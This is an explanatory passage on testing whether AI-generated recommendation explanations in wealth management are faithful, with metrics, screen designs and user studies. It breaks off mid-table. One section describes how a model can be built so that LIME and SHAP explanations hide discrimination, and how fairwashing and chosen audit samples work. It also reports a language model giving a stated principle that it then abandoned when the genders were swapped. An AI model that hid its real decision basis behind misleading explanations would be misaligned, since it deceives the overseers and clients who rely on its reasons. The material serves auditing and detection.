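A useful check on removal tests is to alter inputs that have almost no weight in the explanation. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this for SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using data on Californian house prices and red wine quality. They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. On average, altering 26% to 33% of these low-weight inputs shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance.

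The explanations were far better than random ones, though. For house prices, altering the top-ranked input moved the prediction more than altering the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases. For wine, which has more inputs and stronger correlations, the figure was 74% to 80%. Spieker and colleagues note that an input with a small bar may have a small effect, or matter only in combination with others, so a failed test doesn't prove the explanation is wrong.

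The size of the change also affects the result. If the invented bank took only 4 acceptance points from Fund B, the fund would still win by one point, and acceptance would appear not to matter.

### The disclosure rate

These tests show what happened to one client. To measure how often the screen leaves out an input that mattered, a bank can look at all the cases in which the input changed the outcome and calculate the share in which the screen named it:

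disclosure rate = cases in which the input changed the outcome and the screen named it / cases in which the input changed the outcome

Suppose the invented bank audits 200 recommendations. It sets the acceptance points to zero in each case and ranks the funds again. The recommended fund changes in 60 cases, and the screen had named acceptance in 6 of them, so the disclosure rate is 10%. In the other 54, the manager saw a reason that left out acceptance, even though the system would have recommended a different fund without it. The rate excludes the 140 cases in which the recommendation stayed the same, because acceptance didn't decide them.

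The hint experiments on language models use the same kind of rate, and in those experiments, as in an audit, it is hard to judge what counts as a mention. For example, a screen might describe Fund B as "popular with clients like yours". That suggests the client may accept the fund, but many managers would not realise that the system had estimated this client's likely answer and added points to the fund's score for it. The bank should decide which wordings count as a mention before it starts counting.

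The rate is also based on only 60 cases. If the 200 recommendations are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 20%. That range is narrow enough to show that the screen usually omits acceptance, but too wide to reveal a small improvement after a redesign.

A bank could get a perfect disclosure rate by listing every input on every screen, but managers still couldn't tell which input decided a particular case. To guard against this, the bank can also report how often a listed input actually changed the outcome. If the invented screen listed acceptance in all 200 cases, its disclosure rate would rise to 100%, but acceptance would have decided only 30% of those cases.

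The disclosure rate fits Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to measure how faithful explanations are, and for which tasks and inputs. They argue that any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so it is easy to find a case in which the explanation is unfaithful. A bank could calculate separate disclosure rates for bonds and shares, or for cautious and adventurous clients, to find out where managers can rely on the displayed reasons.

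### Randomised models and near-identical clients

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing explanations by replacing a neural network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or one layer at a time. The weights contain what the network learned from its data, so an explanation that hardly changes after the replacement can't depend on that learning. If a separate language model writes the rationale from the client's file and the fund's fact sheet, the rationale would fail this test whenever the recommended fund stayed the same, because the language model's inputs would not have changed.

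Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls passing a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. The invented template passes because it names acceptance when the new weights make acceptance the larger part of Fund B's score. But with the original weights, it still misleads a manager who wants to know why Fund B beat Fund E. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites evidence that the same explanation method can do well or badly depending on the model and the task.

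The test on near-identical clients relies on a different assumption, that a model probably reasons in similar ways when it makes similar decisions about similar cases. If so, its explanations should also be similar. The bank should begin by generating the explanation more than once for the same client, because even those results can differ.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and cases. In one example, where a model refused a loan, the first run gave the top three inputs as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. The second gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The model, applicant and refusal were the same, but each run drew its own sample of reference cases. The model was also highly confident in its decision, so a bank can't assume that high-confidence recommendations have stable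 explanations.

Replacing the random sample with a summary of typical cases made the runs more alike. But the results could then differ sharply from those based on the full data, so an explanation can be repeatable without being accurate.

Explanations for two similar clients may also differ because the model treats the clients differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. Suppose one client's bond is just below the invented bank's concentration limit and another's is just above it. If both bonds are downgraded and volatile, the first client scores 30, with Shapley bars of 20 for the downgrade and 10 for volatility. The second scores 60, and her downgrade bar is 30. The charts differ because crossing the limit has a large effect on the score, and smoothing out the difference would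 make them less faithful to the model.

### Predicting the system's next choice

If an explanation reveals how a system works, it should help people predict what the system will do next. Whether it helps managers do their jobs better is a separate question, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using that as a measure of faithfulness.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, the students studied examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again, so any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. In another version, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered case.

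One of the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Students predicted its output correctly about 71% of the time without explanations, and LIME improved this by about 11 percentage points. A method that compares each case with a similar known example improved students' predictions for altered cases by about 10 percentage points when results for this model and one that classified film reviews were combined. The other three methods had no clear effect, although the study was too small to rule out moderate effects. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right, which is another reason not to rely on managers' opinions of a dashboard.

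Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a similar test for language models that explain their own answers, with other language models making the predictions. They measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If managers predicted the recommended fund correctly 60% of the time without the displayed reasons and 70% with them, the reasons would reduce prediction errors by 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered cases on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, explanations reduced errors by 11% to 37%, so they contained information about how the models decided.

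However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

A better-worded explanation doesn't necessarily help people or software predict a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict how others would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence improved accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the influential evidence as more fluent prose, accuracy improved by about 2 points. This suggests banks should be careful about polishing their rationales, though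 managers may respond differently from a language model.

The test cases matter as much as the participants. If the fund that lowers risk most is also always the one that clients accept most readily, managers who believe the invented screen will predict every recommendation correctly. The bank has to include clients for whom the two funds differ. Mayne and colleagues add that changing only one input misses the effects of combinations, while changing too much tests what the predictor knows about the world instead of what the explanation revealed.

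### When several stages decide

An explanation can accurately describe the trigger, the filter or the ranking and still omit the stage that decided the recommendation. For example, "lower risk" is a good explanation of why the invented system raised an alert about the bond, but a poor one of why it ranked Fund B above Fund E.

The stage that decides the recommendation may also be outside the ranking. Suppose the invented bank also offers Fund F, which would score 85 for this client, with 60 points for risk reduction and 25 for acceptance. The client needs her money in 20 years, but someone typed 2 in her file by mistake. The filter therefore removes Fund F, which is meant for people who can invest for at least 5 years.

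The ranking never receives Fund F, so a bar chart that compares Fund B with Fund E would be entirely faithful to the ranking. The bank could alter every input to the ranking and find nothing wrong. The client would still get Fund B instead of Fund F because of the filter and the typing error. Her manager knows her plans and could have corrected the error if the screen had shown it.

To find such cases, the bank has to rerun the whole sequence, from the client's data to the screen, changing one stage at a time. Switching off the filter would put Fund F first, but changing the ranking's weights would not bring it back. The bank can then calculate the filter's disclosure rate from the cases in which the filter changed the recommended fund. This requires a record of the products each stage removed, which a bank that stores only the final list won't have.

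*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* presents DeepSHAP, a method that traces a score through several models by passing attributions back from each model to the one before it. It works even if separate institutions own the models, an arrangement the researchers say is common in finance. If a bank bought a risk score from a data company and used it in its own ranking, DeepSHAP could attribute part of the final score to the data company's inputs. But attributing Fund B's score doesn't reveal that the filter removed Fund F, so the bank would still have to rerun the sequence.

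### Explanations built to mislead

Someone who controls a model may also want its explanations to hide how it works, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that this is possible. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. A model that treats these cases differently can discriminate against real people without its explanations revealing it.

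The researchers tried this with models that decided only by race or gender, using data on reoffending, crime and credit. When the disguise used a single harmless input, LIME ranked that input first in at least nine out of ten test cases. SHAP was harder to fool, but in most cases it still ranked something other than race or gender first.

Fairwashing means manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. It often involves a simple stand-in model that imitates the real one but appears fairer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one way to detect this by checking whether the stand-in imitates the real model equally well for different groups of people. Large differences are suspicious, but any imperfect stand-in will produce some differences, and the paper concludes that detection can't eliminate fairwashing in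 general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that detecting some forms is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method could do it efficiently in every case.

Cryptography offers a partial defence. With *ExpProof* (2025), a company commits to one model without revealing it, then proves mathematically that each explanation came from that model by an agreed method. This prevents the company from using one model for its decisions and a more respectable one for its explanations. The proof would probably not expose a model like those of Slack and colleagues, because LIME's explanation of such a model would be calculated correctly and still mislead.

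A company can also make its system look better than it is by choosing which cases are audited. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes research in which carefully selected samples made a biased system appear fair while still resembling the original data. Whoever audits the invented bank's 200 recommendations should therefore draw the sample themselves rather than leave it to the team that designed the screen.

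These studies show that this is possible, but they don't show that banks do it. A bank can end up with innocent-looking reasons without anyone intending to deceive. Its designers might try several templates and keep the one that managers find clearest, which could easily be "lowers this client's risk". The disclosure rate for acceptance would then be just as low as if the designers had set out to hide it.

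## Arranging reasons on the screen

The sentence "Fund B lowers this client's risk" could stay on the invented bank's screen if the rest of the screen supplied the information it leaves out. The manager has to decide whether the client should sell the bond, how much of it to sell, what to buy instead and whether the data are right, and needs different information for each decision.

### What banks show their advisers

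Most public descriptions of advisers' screens come from press releases and interviews, which list features but give little detail on how the reasons are worded. One of the fuller accounts is Financial Planning's *Behind UBS' AI strategy to win wallet share, client leads*, an interview with Joe Cordeira, the Swiss bank's chief data and analytics officer. UBS's system for its American advisers, STAAT Insights, covers 400 scenarios, some of them about investments. If a share surges and becomes too large a part of a client's portfolio, the adviser gets an alert with possible solutions, such as rebalancing or a hedge. Advisers also get a briefing before client meetings. According to Celent (2026), which gave the system an award, advisers can look up further insights at their workstations.

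UBS built the system by modeling how its best advisers served their clients. The system may therefore make a suggestion because good advisers usually make it in that situation, rather than because it has calculated that the suggestion will benefit this client.

Some banks' tools mainly supply information and leave the reasoning to the manager. Citi's Client 360 puts holdings, call logs and the client's interests on one screen, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Arms Wealth Advisors With 4 AI Tools to Cut Busywork* (2026). At launch, HSBC's Wealth Intelligence tool for its private bank summarised research and news from more than 10,000 sources. HSBC planned for the tool to identify suitable products for clients in the next stage (HSBC, 2025).

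Finextra (2017) reported that Standard Chartered's Personalised Investment Ideas put ideas for funds and bonds on the relationship manager's tablet. After talking to the manager, the client received an email with suggestions to buy, sell or hold and a rationale for them. The explanation therefore began on the manager's screen but also had to work for the client.

Morgan Stanley planned to send its advisers multiple-choice recommendations, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley to arm its financial advisers with algorithms* (2017). The firm later put more weight on contact with clients. Jeff McMillan, the firm's chief analytics officer, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pursuit of AI-Driven Wealth Management* that it is often enough for the system to remind clients that the adviser is looking out for them. An adviser who only wants an occasion to call may not care why the system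 picked a topic, but she needs to know why once she and the client discuss a particular trade.

### A complete screen for the invented client

Suppose the invented client has a portfolio of €2 million, including €300,000 in the downgraded bond, and the bank treats any bond above 10% of a portfolio as too concentrated. A complete screen could look like this:

| Element | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
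| Action and size | Sell the whole bond holding (€300,000, or 15% of the portfolio) and buy Fund B. |
| Reason to sell | An agency downgraded the bond, and it exceeds the 10% limit. Moving €100,000 into a fund would end the alert. |
| Reason for Fund B | Fund B ranks first because the client is more likely to accept it. Fund E would lower her risk more. |
| Scores | Fund B: 40 for risk reduction + 30 for likely acceptance = 70. Fund E: 50 + 15 = 65. |
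| Costs and the bank's interest | Either switch costs the client €1,500. The bank earns €1,800 a year from Fund B and €1,200 from Fund E. The ranking doesn't use these earnings. |
| Uncertainty | Fund E would rank first if Fund B's acceptance estimate were 6 points lower. |
| Age and source of data | Rating: yesterday, from the agency. Risk profile: 14 months old, from the client's answers. Time horizon: 2 years, typed by staff, unconfirmed. |
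| Reasons against | Selling now fixes a loss of €24,000. The bond will repay in full in three years if its issuer stays solvent. |
| Rejected alternatives | Fund F would score 85, but it requires a horizon of 5 years. |
| Controls | Accept, choose Fund E, change the amount, correct the data, or reject and give a reason. |

Seeing the size of the recommended action lets the manager consider a smaller one, such as selling only a third of the bond. Without the amounts, she might treat the decision as all or nothing. The smaller sale would end the alert, but the client would still own €200,000 of a downgraded bond.

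The screen should give separate reasons for selling and buying because the manager may agree with one and not the other. If it combines them, she may accept Fund B just because she agrees that the bond is a problem. Showing the acceptance term lets her replace the system's prediction about the client with her own. That term would be an odd reason to give the client, though, so the client's version should compare the two funds' risks and costs and let the client choose.

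The manager needs the costs to judge whether switching is worthwhile, and the bank's earnings to judge whether its interests differ from the client's. Cordeira openly acknowledged UBS's interest, saying that when advisers persuade clients to move assets from other firms, clients can get better returns and "obviously, UBS gets assets." On the invented screen, showing the earnings alone could make the manager suspect that they are why Fund B ranks first, so the screen also includes a statement that the ranking ignores them. Even so, if the bank once paid managers to promote Fund B, more clients will have bought it, and a model trained on those purchases may overestimate how readily this client would accept it.

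### Doubts, data and alternatives

Showing uncertainty helps the manager decide how much checking a recommendation needs. A bare "80% confidence" could refer to the fund's return, the client's likely answer or the ranking. The invented screen instead shows that a six-point change in the acceptance estimate would reverse the ranking. It doesn't show how likely an error of that size is, but the bank could estimate this by comparing past acceptance estimates with clients' actual answers.

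The relationship manager can use the age and source of the data to decide which facts to check with the client. Seeing "unconfirmed" next to the mistyped horizon, for example, should prompt her to ask about it. Such errors can be hard to find because client data are often spread across several systems. Yannick Decaumont, who runs the Middle Eastern business of the software company Crealogix, describes this problem in Khaleej Times' *UAE banks urged to focus on client outcomes* (2026) and considers ownership of the data a bigger barrier than technology.

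Source labels can also affect how people judge advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on financial advice with 285 American adults. Labelling the advice as coming from an expert was most clearly associated with how knowledgeable its source seemed. If the invented bank put "from our investment experts" at the top of the screen, managers might think an expert had chosen Fund B, when the experts had only supplied a view on bonds. It is safer to put each label next to the fact it applies to.

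Reasons against the proposal help the manager decide whether to raise it. If they are missing, she may first hear about the €24,000 loss from the client. Rejected alternatives let her check whether the system compared the right products. Fund F's entry shows her that the horizon affected the recommendation, which she might not realise from the date and source alone. However, she could be tempted to change the horizon just to get Fund F through the filter, so the bank should ask the client to confirm any correction.

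### Accepting, editing and rejecting

The dashboard's controls determine what a manager can do when she finds a problem with a recommendation. If she can only accept or reject it, she may send the client a recommendation that is only roughly right, or reject it and leave the client with the risky bond.

Choosing Fund E changes only today's proposal for this client. Correcting the investment horizon in the client's file should make the system run again, which would put Fund F first and also improve the client's later recommendations. If the manager could only replace Fund B by hand, the error would stay in the file.

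The bank also needs to know why the relationship manager rejected a proposal, especially if it uses the responses to train the system. Reasons such as "the client would refuse", "the data are wrong" and "Fund E is better for her" require different corrections. Decaumont recommends monitoring how often advisers override AI recommendations and why. He says a very low rate may mean that advisers don't challenge the system enough, and a very high rate may mean that they have little confidence in it. The rate alone doesn't show which overrides were right.

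### A prototype that records its recommendations

*An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a dashboard with many of these elements. The software is for private investors without a relationship manager, and no real users have tried it yet. An investor types a goal in ordinary words, and the software assigns it to one of six mandates, such as preserving capital. A component called a router then divides the decision among four "experts", parts of the model trained for momentum, growth, defence and tax. In one example, the goal was the largest gain in a year, and the router gave all the weight to the growth expert.

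For each recommendation, the dashboard shows the mandate and expert behind it, the proposed action, the change in the holding's share of the portfolio, a confidence score and the tax effect. The investor has to confirm a trade before it goes to the broker.

The tax reasons are particularly easy to check. In one example, an investor owns 50 Apple shares bought at $133.26 each, and the price is now $190.38. Selling now would leave a gain of $2,170 after tax. Waiting 26 days for the lower long-term rate would leave $2,427 at the same price, so the system recommends waiting. Anyone with the purchase records and tax rates can verify the $257 difference, although the value of the shares could change by more than that in 26 days. The expert's name is less informative because it shows which part of the model chose a share, but not why.

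A separate language model reviews each proposed trade and can block or flag it but can't propose a different one. When its tools for finding news and company earnings failed, the dashboard showed that they had failed. A bank's screen should do the same, since a manager who sees no bad news might otherwise assume that the system had searched for it.

The software also logs every recommendation and trade. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry, so if someone altered an old entry, the hash in the next one would no longer match. An outside service adds the time. The log can provide strong evidence of what the dashboard displayed and when, but not that a displayed reason was the actual basis for the recommendation.

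Pishehvar's own experience shows why. The model had an optional part for processing news, which Pishehvar assumed the software activated automatically, but the software didn't run it for two release cycles. If the dashboard had given news as a reason during that time, the log would have recorded a false reason with a valid timestamp.

### Evidence for and against each option

The complete screen still begins with a recommendation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, in 2023. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI that helps people form and evaluate hypotheses but leaves the decision to them. The manager in the invented example would see the evidence for and against Fund B, Fund E and keeping the bond, with none marked as the best.

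This design removes one faithfulness problem, because the system makes no final choice that it must explain. But software still selects the options and the evidence, so a balanced comparison can leave out Fund F without the manager knowing.

Reicherts and colleagues describe two tests of such designs. Ma and colleagues compared three systems, which either recommended an answer, gave a balanced list of evidence, or argued against the user's preferred answer. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations weren't always the most effective. Users were classifying texts, a much simpler task than advising a client.

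Zhang and colleagues worked with airline pilots, who had more difficulty combining information from several sources than interpreting it. Pilots accepted continuous support, such as highlighting problems at nearby airports, more readily than recommendations, and it led to less over-reliance. Pilots decided faster when the support also included recommendations. This may be a better model for private banking because relationship managers also combine information from many sources, though pilots' decisions are usually more urgent.

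### Asking for the manager's view first

A bank could also ask the manager for her view before showing her a recommendation, so that it can't influence her first thoughts. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that methods like this, which force people to think, can reduce over-reliance. But Reicherts and colleagues note that crowd workers doing simple tasks have tended to prefer systems that require less effort.

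Reicherts and colleagues tested a version of this idea for investments. In their tool, ExtendAI, users write down the trades they plan and why, and the tool then inserts comments into their text, for example about diversification. It is instructed not to recommend particular funds. They compared it with RecommendAI, which proposes trades at the press of a button. Both tools used the language model GPT-4o.

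The 21 participants came mainly from the researchers' networks, and 18 had experience of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on stock markets like shares. Each built a portfolio from 31 ETFs for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. Like relationship managers, they were investing for someone else. They first chose ETFs without help, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each assistant, in random order. The researchers invented the later prices and news.

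| Result | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| ETFs opened for more detail | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Increase in number of countries | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Workload score | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 67% | 43% |
| Found that it gave new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

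Writing the rationale took 8.4 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all the extra time with ExtendAI. A manager might spend that long on a large switch but not on every alert.

The researchers conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, meaning better diversification. The evidence is weak. The number of countries varied far more between participants than between assistants, and RecommendAI did slightly better at balancing sectors. The researchers used no statistical tests because the study was exploratory.

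Satisfaction with RecommendAI dropped, and the researchers suggest that participants relied on it too much, or felt less responsible for its choices and blamed it when those choices went badly. One participant admitted following its instructions without much thought. But others found concrete proposals easier to act on, and some found ExtendAI's comments too general.

Committing to a view also has a disadvantage. Participants who had already thought hard about their plan tended to get little from ExtendAI, and some admitted they held on to their own ideas or looked for comments that confirmed them. Some also found the feedback too positive, and the hint experiments showed that an opinion in the prompt can sway a language model. The invented bank could avoid this by calculating its ranking separately and showing it after the relationship manager has written a sentence about what she would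 do.

### A short reason first, details on request

A manager with many clients won't read ten rows for every alert. Layered disclosure shows a short reason first and the rest if she asks. This saves time on simple cases and makes the main point easier to find, but she may never open the details.

Reicherts and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk. One participant described skimming RecommendAI's text and drawing a conclusion from the headline. Participants also opened about a third fewer ETFs for more detail with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI. The study didn't test layered disclosure directly, and participants had already looked at most of the ETFs in the first phase. Still, a specific proposal may have made them less inclined to look further.

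Information that could change the manager's decision therefore belongs in the first layer. For the invented client, that layer could read: "Consider selling this bond, because it has been downgraded and the holding is too large. Fund B ranks first because the client is more likely to accept it, but Fund E would lower her risk more. Please confirm her 2-year horizon, because it rules out Fund F." The individual scores and most of the dates can appear after a click.

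What belongs in the first layer varies by client. An old risk profile, for example, may affect some recommendations much more than others. The software could change each doubtful input within a plausible range, rerun the recommendation, and move the input to the first layer if the result changes.

The bank can record how often managers open the details, but a low rate is hard to interpret because the short reason may have been enough. The bank would learn more by taking cases where the details contained a good reason to reject the proposal and checking whether managers opened them and what they then decided.

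## What explanations do to decisions

A bank that shows relationship managers the reasons for a recommendation presumably expects them to make better decisions. It could test this most directly by showing the reasons to a random half of its managers and comparing how often each half followed good and bad recommendations. None of the studies below did this. The closest ones tested bankers who saw no reasons, experts without a comparison group, and clients without a relationship manager.

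### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers a new way to invest by lending money to individual borrowers. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for about 73% of loans that weren't in its training data.

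Twenty-seven experienced bankers from two branches each judged ten loans in September 2021. For each loan, they saw seven facts, such as its size, the interest rate and the borrower's income. They then put the loan in one of seven risk classes and decided whether to recommend it to a typical customer. After that, they saw the AI's risk class and could change both answers. The researchers drew two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

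The bankers moved only part of the way towards the AI's recommendations. Their final risk classes still differed from the AI's by 0.93 classes on average, and their recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers didn't compromise the quality of the advice, but 27 bankers are too few to estimate the effect precisely. Calculating back from the reported p-value of 0.23 gives a plausible range from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

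The paper doesn't mention any explanation on the bankers' screen. They saw the AI's risk class and the same seven facts the AI had used, but not how it weighed them. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation to invest or not, so that the bankers would think about the risk for themselves. The study is therefore good evidence on how bankers combine their own judgement with an unexplained score, but it can't show whether reasons would have helped them recognise the AI's mistakes.

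The researchers then tested how customers responded to the advice. They gave customers visiting the two branches €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and randomly assigned them to one of three sources of advice. Customers made each decision before and after receiving the advice, and at least a tenth of the customers would have one decision paid out for real. The analysis covers 130 people.

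| Label on the advice | Advice the customer received | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The AI's own | 45 |
| Banker working with AI | The bankers' most common final answer for each loan | 42 |
| Banker | The same as in the row above, without mentioning the AI | 43 |

For the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when it was labeled as coming from a banker working with AI, and 68% of the time when it was labeled as coming from AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew the banker had used AI. So customers seem to have responded to the banker's involvement rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI together make fewer mistakes.

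The effect was larger for riskier loans, at 21 points. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 100 German speakers received the same advice with the same stated accuracy, whichever label they saw. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable following advice when a person was involved.

This trust helped customers earn an estimated 45% more when the label mentioned a banker working with AI than when it mentioned only AI. But the advice was right for seven of the ten loans under every label, so anything that made customers follow it more often would probably have helped them. The researchers warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable.

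A relationship manager who recommends Fund B to a client after the system suggests it probably adds the same kind of weight to the system's recommendation. The client can't tell whether she compared Fund B with Fund E or just read one sentence about it. Her review, whatever its legal effect, protects the client only if she has enough information to notice a poor recommendation.

### Correction or persuasion

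In J.P. Morgan's study of matching investors with startups, experts received explanations and then accepted all 35 of the matches they had rated low. The study did not establish whether the explanations had corrected the experts' judgment or only persuaded them.

A partial check is possible because Kaur and colleagues list the investor's declared industry interests for four of the matches that the experts had thought were outside the investor's industry focus.

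| What the company does | Industries the investor had declared | Who seems right |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility technology platform | Software | The system |
| Web and mobile applications | Biotechnology, networking, transportation and others, but not software | The experts |
| Online sales of personal products | Commercial products, software and others | Unclear |
| Online marine platform | Leisure, software and others | Unclear |

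On this reading, the explanations led the experts to correct a mistake in one case and may have misled them in another. Declared interests are an imperfect check because investors sometimes buy outside them. Four published examples are also not enough to judge the other 31 cases.

No expert rejected a match because its explanation was weak, which is also suspicious. An explanation can help by showing that a recommendation is poorly grounded, for example because the "similar" investor isn't very similar. If even a few of the 35 matches were bad, the explanations failed to reveal it.

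The study had no control group, and the paper doesn't report how many experts took part. Some experts might have changed their minds just because someone asked them to look again. In a better test, a second group would have reconsidered the matches without explanations, and some matches would have been deliberately bad, with explanations from the same template. If the experts had accepted the bad matches too, that would have been clear evidence that the explanations were persuading them.

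### A chart of the typical client

Evidence from clients is stronger in one respect, because researchers have randomly varied whether clients saw an explanation. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports such a trial on the website of a leading French robo-adviser, a company whose software recommends portfolios directly to clients. Each client fills in a questionnaire and receives a risk score from 2 to 10. The recommended portfolio ranges from mostly capital-protected funds at a score of 2 to entirely shares at a score of 10. The client can accept it or choose a portfolio with a different score.

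The trial covered 4,645 contracts signed over 105 days. About half the clients saw only the recommendation. The others also saw a chart with bars for their investment horizon, need to withdraw money, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% without it.

With this many contracts, the result is fairly precise. By a rough calculation, the true effect is between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5. The chart also had no reliable effect on how far clients moved from the recommended score, or on how often they opened the page where they could change it. The researchers searched for groups of clients who responded differently and found little.

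The bars came from the company's real scoring rule, so the chart didn't depend on an approximation such as LIME. But they showed averages for all clients with the same score, not each client's own values. A client who scored 9 because she had a very long horizon would have seen the same bars as one who scored 9 because he was wealthy and liked risk. The chart accurately showed how the rule worked in general, but not which of a client's own answers had produced the score.

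This also makes the chart a poor way to find errors. A client whose horizon had been mistyped would still have seen the typical horizon for her score. She might have noticed it didn't match her plans, but she could easily have assumed she was an unusual client. The trial is therefore strong evidence that this chart didn't raise acceptance, but much weaker evidence about explanations of a client's own score.

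Many clients also seem to have known what they wanted before they saw any recommendation. In 1,645 of the 2,093 contracts where clients chose a different score, they chose a higher one. Among those who turned down an 8, nearly three quarters chose 10. An explanation of why the software had calculated an 8 was unlikely to matter much to someone who had already decided to buy only shares.

Acceptance was more closely related to how clients used the site than to the chart. Clients on phones had about 37% higher odds of accepting than those on computers, and first-time users had about 39% higher odds than returning ones. The researchers didn't assign clients to phones or computers, so the difference between devices may come from the kind of person who uses each.

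The company's confidentiality rules kept the researchers from registering their analysis in advance and limited their data to clients who signed a contract. If the chart had led some people to leave the site without signing, the acceptance rates wouldn't show it.

### A paragraph of reasons for a pension portfolio

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the explanations were sentences instead of bars. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, they divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products. An AI system then recommended a portfolio, and they could change their own. They received a small bonus based on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

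The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommended portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive one with 30% in a single very risky product, while GPT-4o had produced a more cautious and diversified one. Half the participants in each group also saw a short paragraph from the same model about how the portfolio balanced return and stability.

To measure how much of the advice people took, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

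position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

Here A, C and p list the shares of the eleven products in the aggressive recommendation, the cautious recommendation and the participant's portfolio. The numerator multiplies the two differences product by product and adds the results. Dividing by the denominator gives the cautious recommendation a position of 0 and the aggressive one a position of 1. If one group averaged 0.30 and the other 0.67, 37% of the difference between the recommendations would have passed into people's portfolios.

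The actual figure, after adjusting for people's starting portfolios, was 36.8%. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. Participants randomly assigned the aggressive recommendation put about 14 percentage points more into high-risk products than those assigned the cautious one, but there was no detectable difference in their expected return per unit of risk.

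The paragraph of reasons had no detectable effect. The pass-through was 32.4% without it and 41.2% with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.179). The reasons may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a small decrease to a large increase of about 22 percentage points. The French trial produced a much more precise estimate, but for a less personal explanation.

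The rationales in the Korean experiment also couldn't explain why a portfolio suited a particular person, because everyone in a group received the same one, or why the model had produced that portfolio and not another. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which appeared only 16 times. GPT-4 Turbo's most common portfolio appeared 32 times out of 100.

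After making their decisions, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for about 3%. Choi and colleagues note that people who had ignored the advice may have decided afterwards that their own portfolio was better. A direct comparison of the two portfolios' risk and return might have helped these participants more than a paragraph about balance, but the experiment didn't test this.

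### Appropriate reliance

Neither trial measured whether the recommendation suited the person who received it, which matters because a good explanation should sometimes lead people to refuse. If the French chart had led clients with suitable scores to accept more often and clients with unsuitable scores to accept less often, the overall acceptance rate might not have changed.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. Suppose relationship managers at the invented bank receive 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. The table shows what they might do when given no reasons, reasons that only make the recommendations more convincing, or reasons that help them tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

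| Advice | Manager's response | Result | No reasons | Convincing reasons | Informative reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Appropriate reliance | 56 | 63 | 68 |
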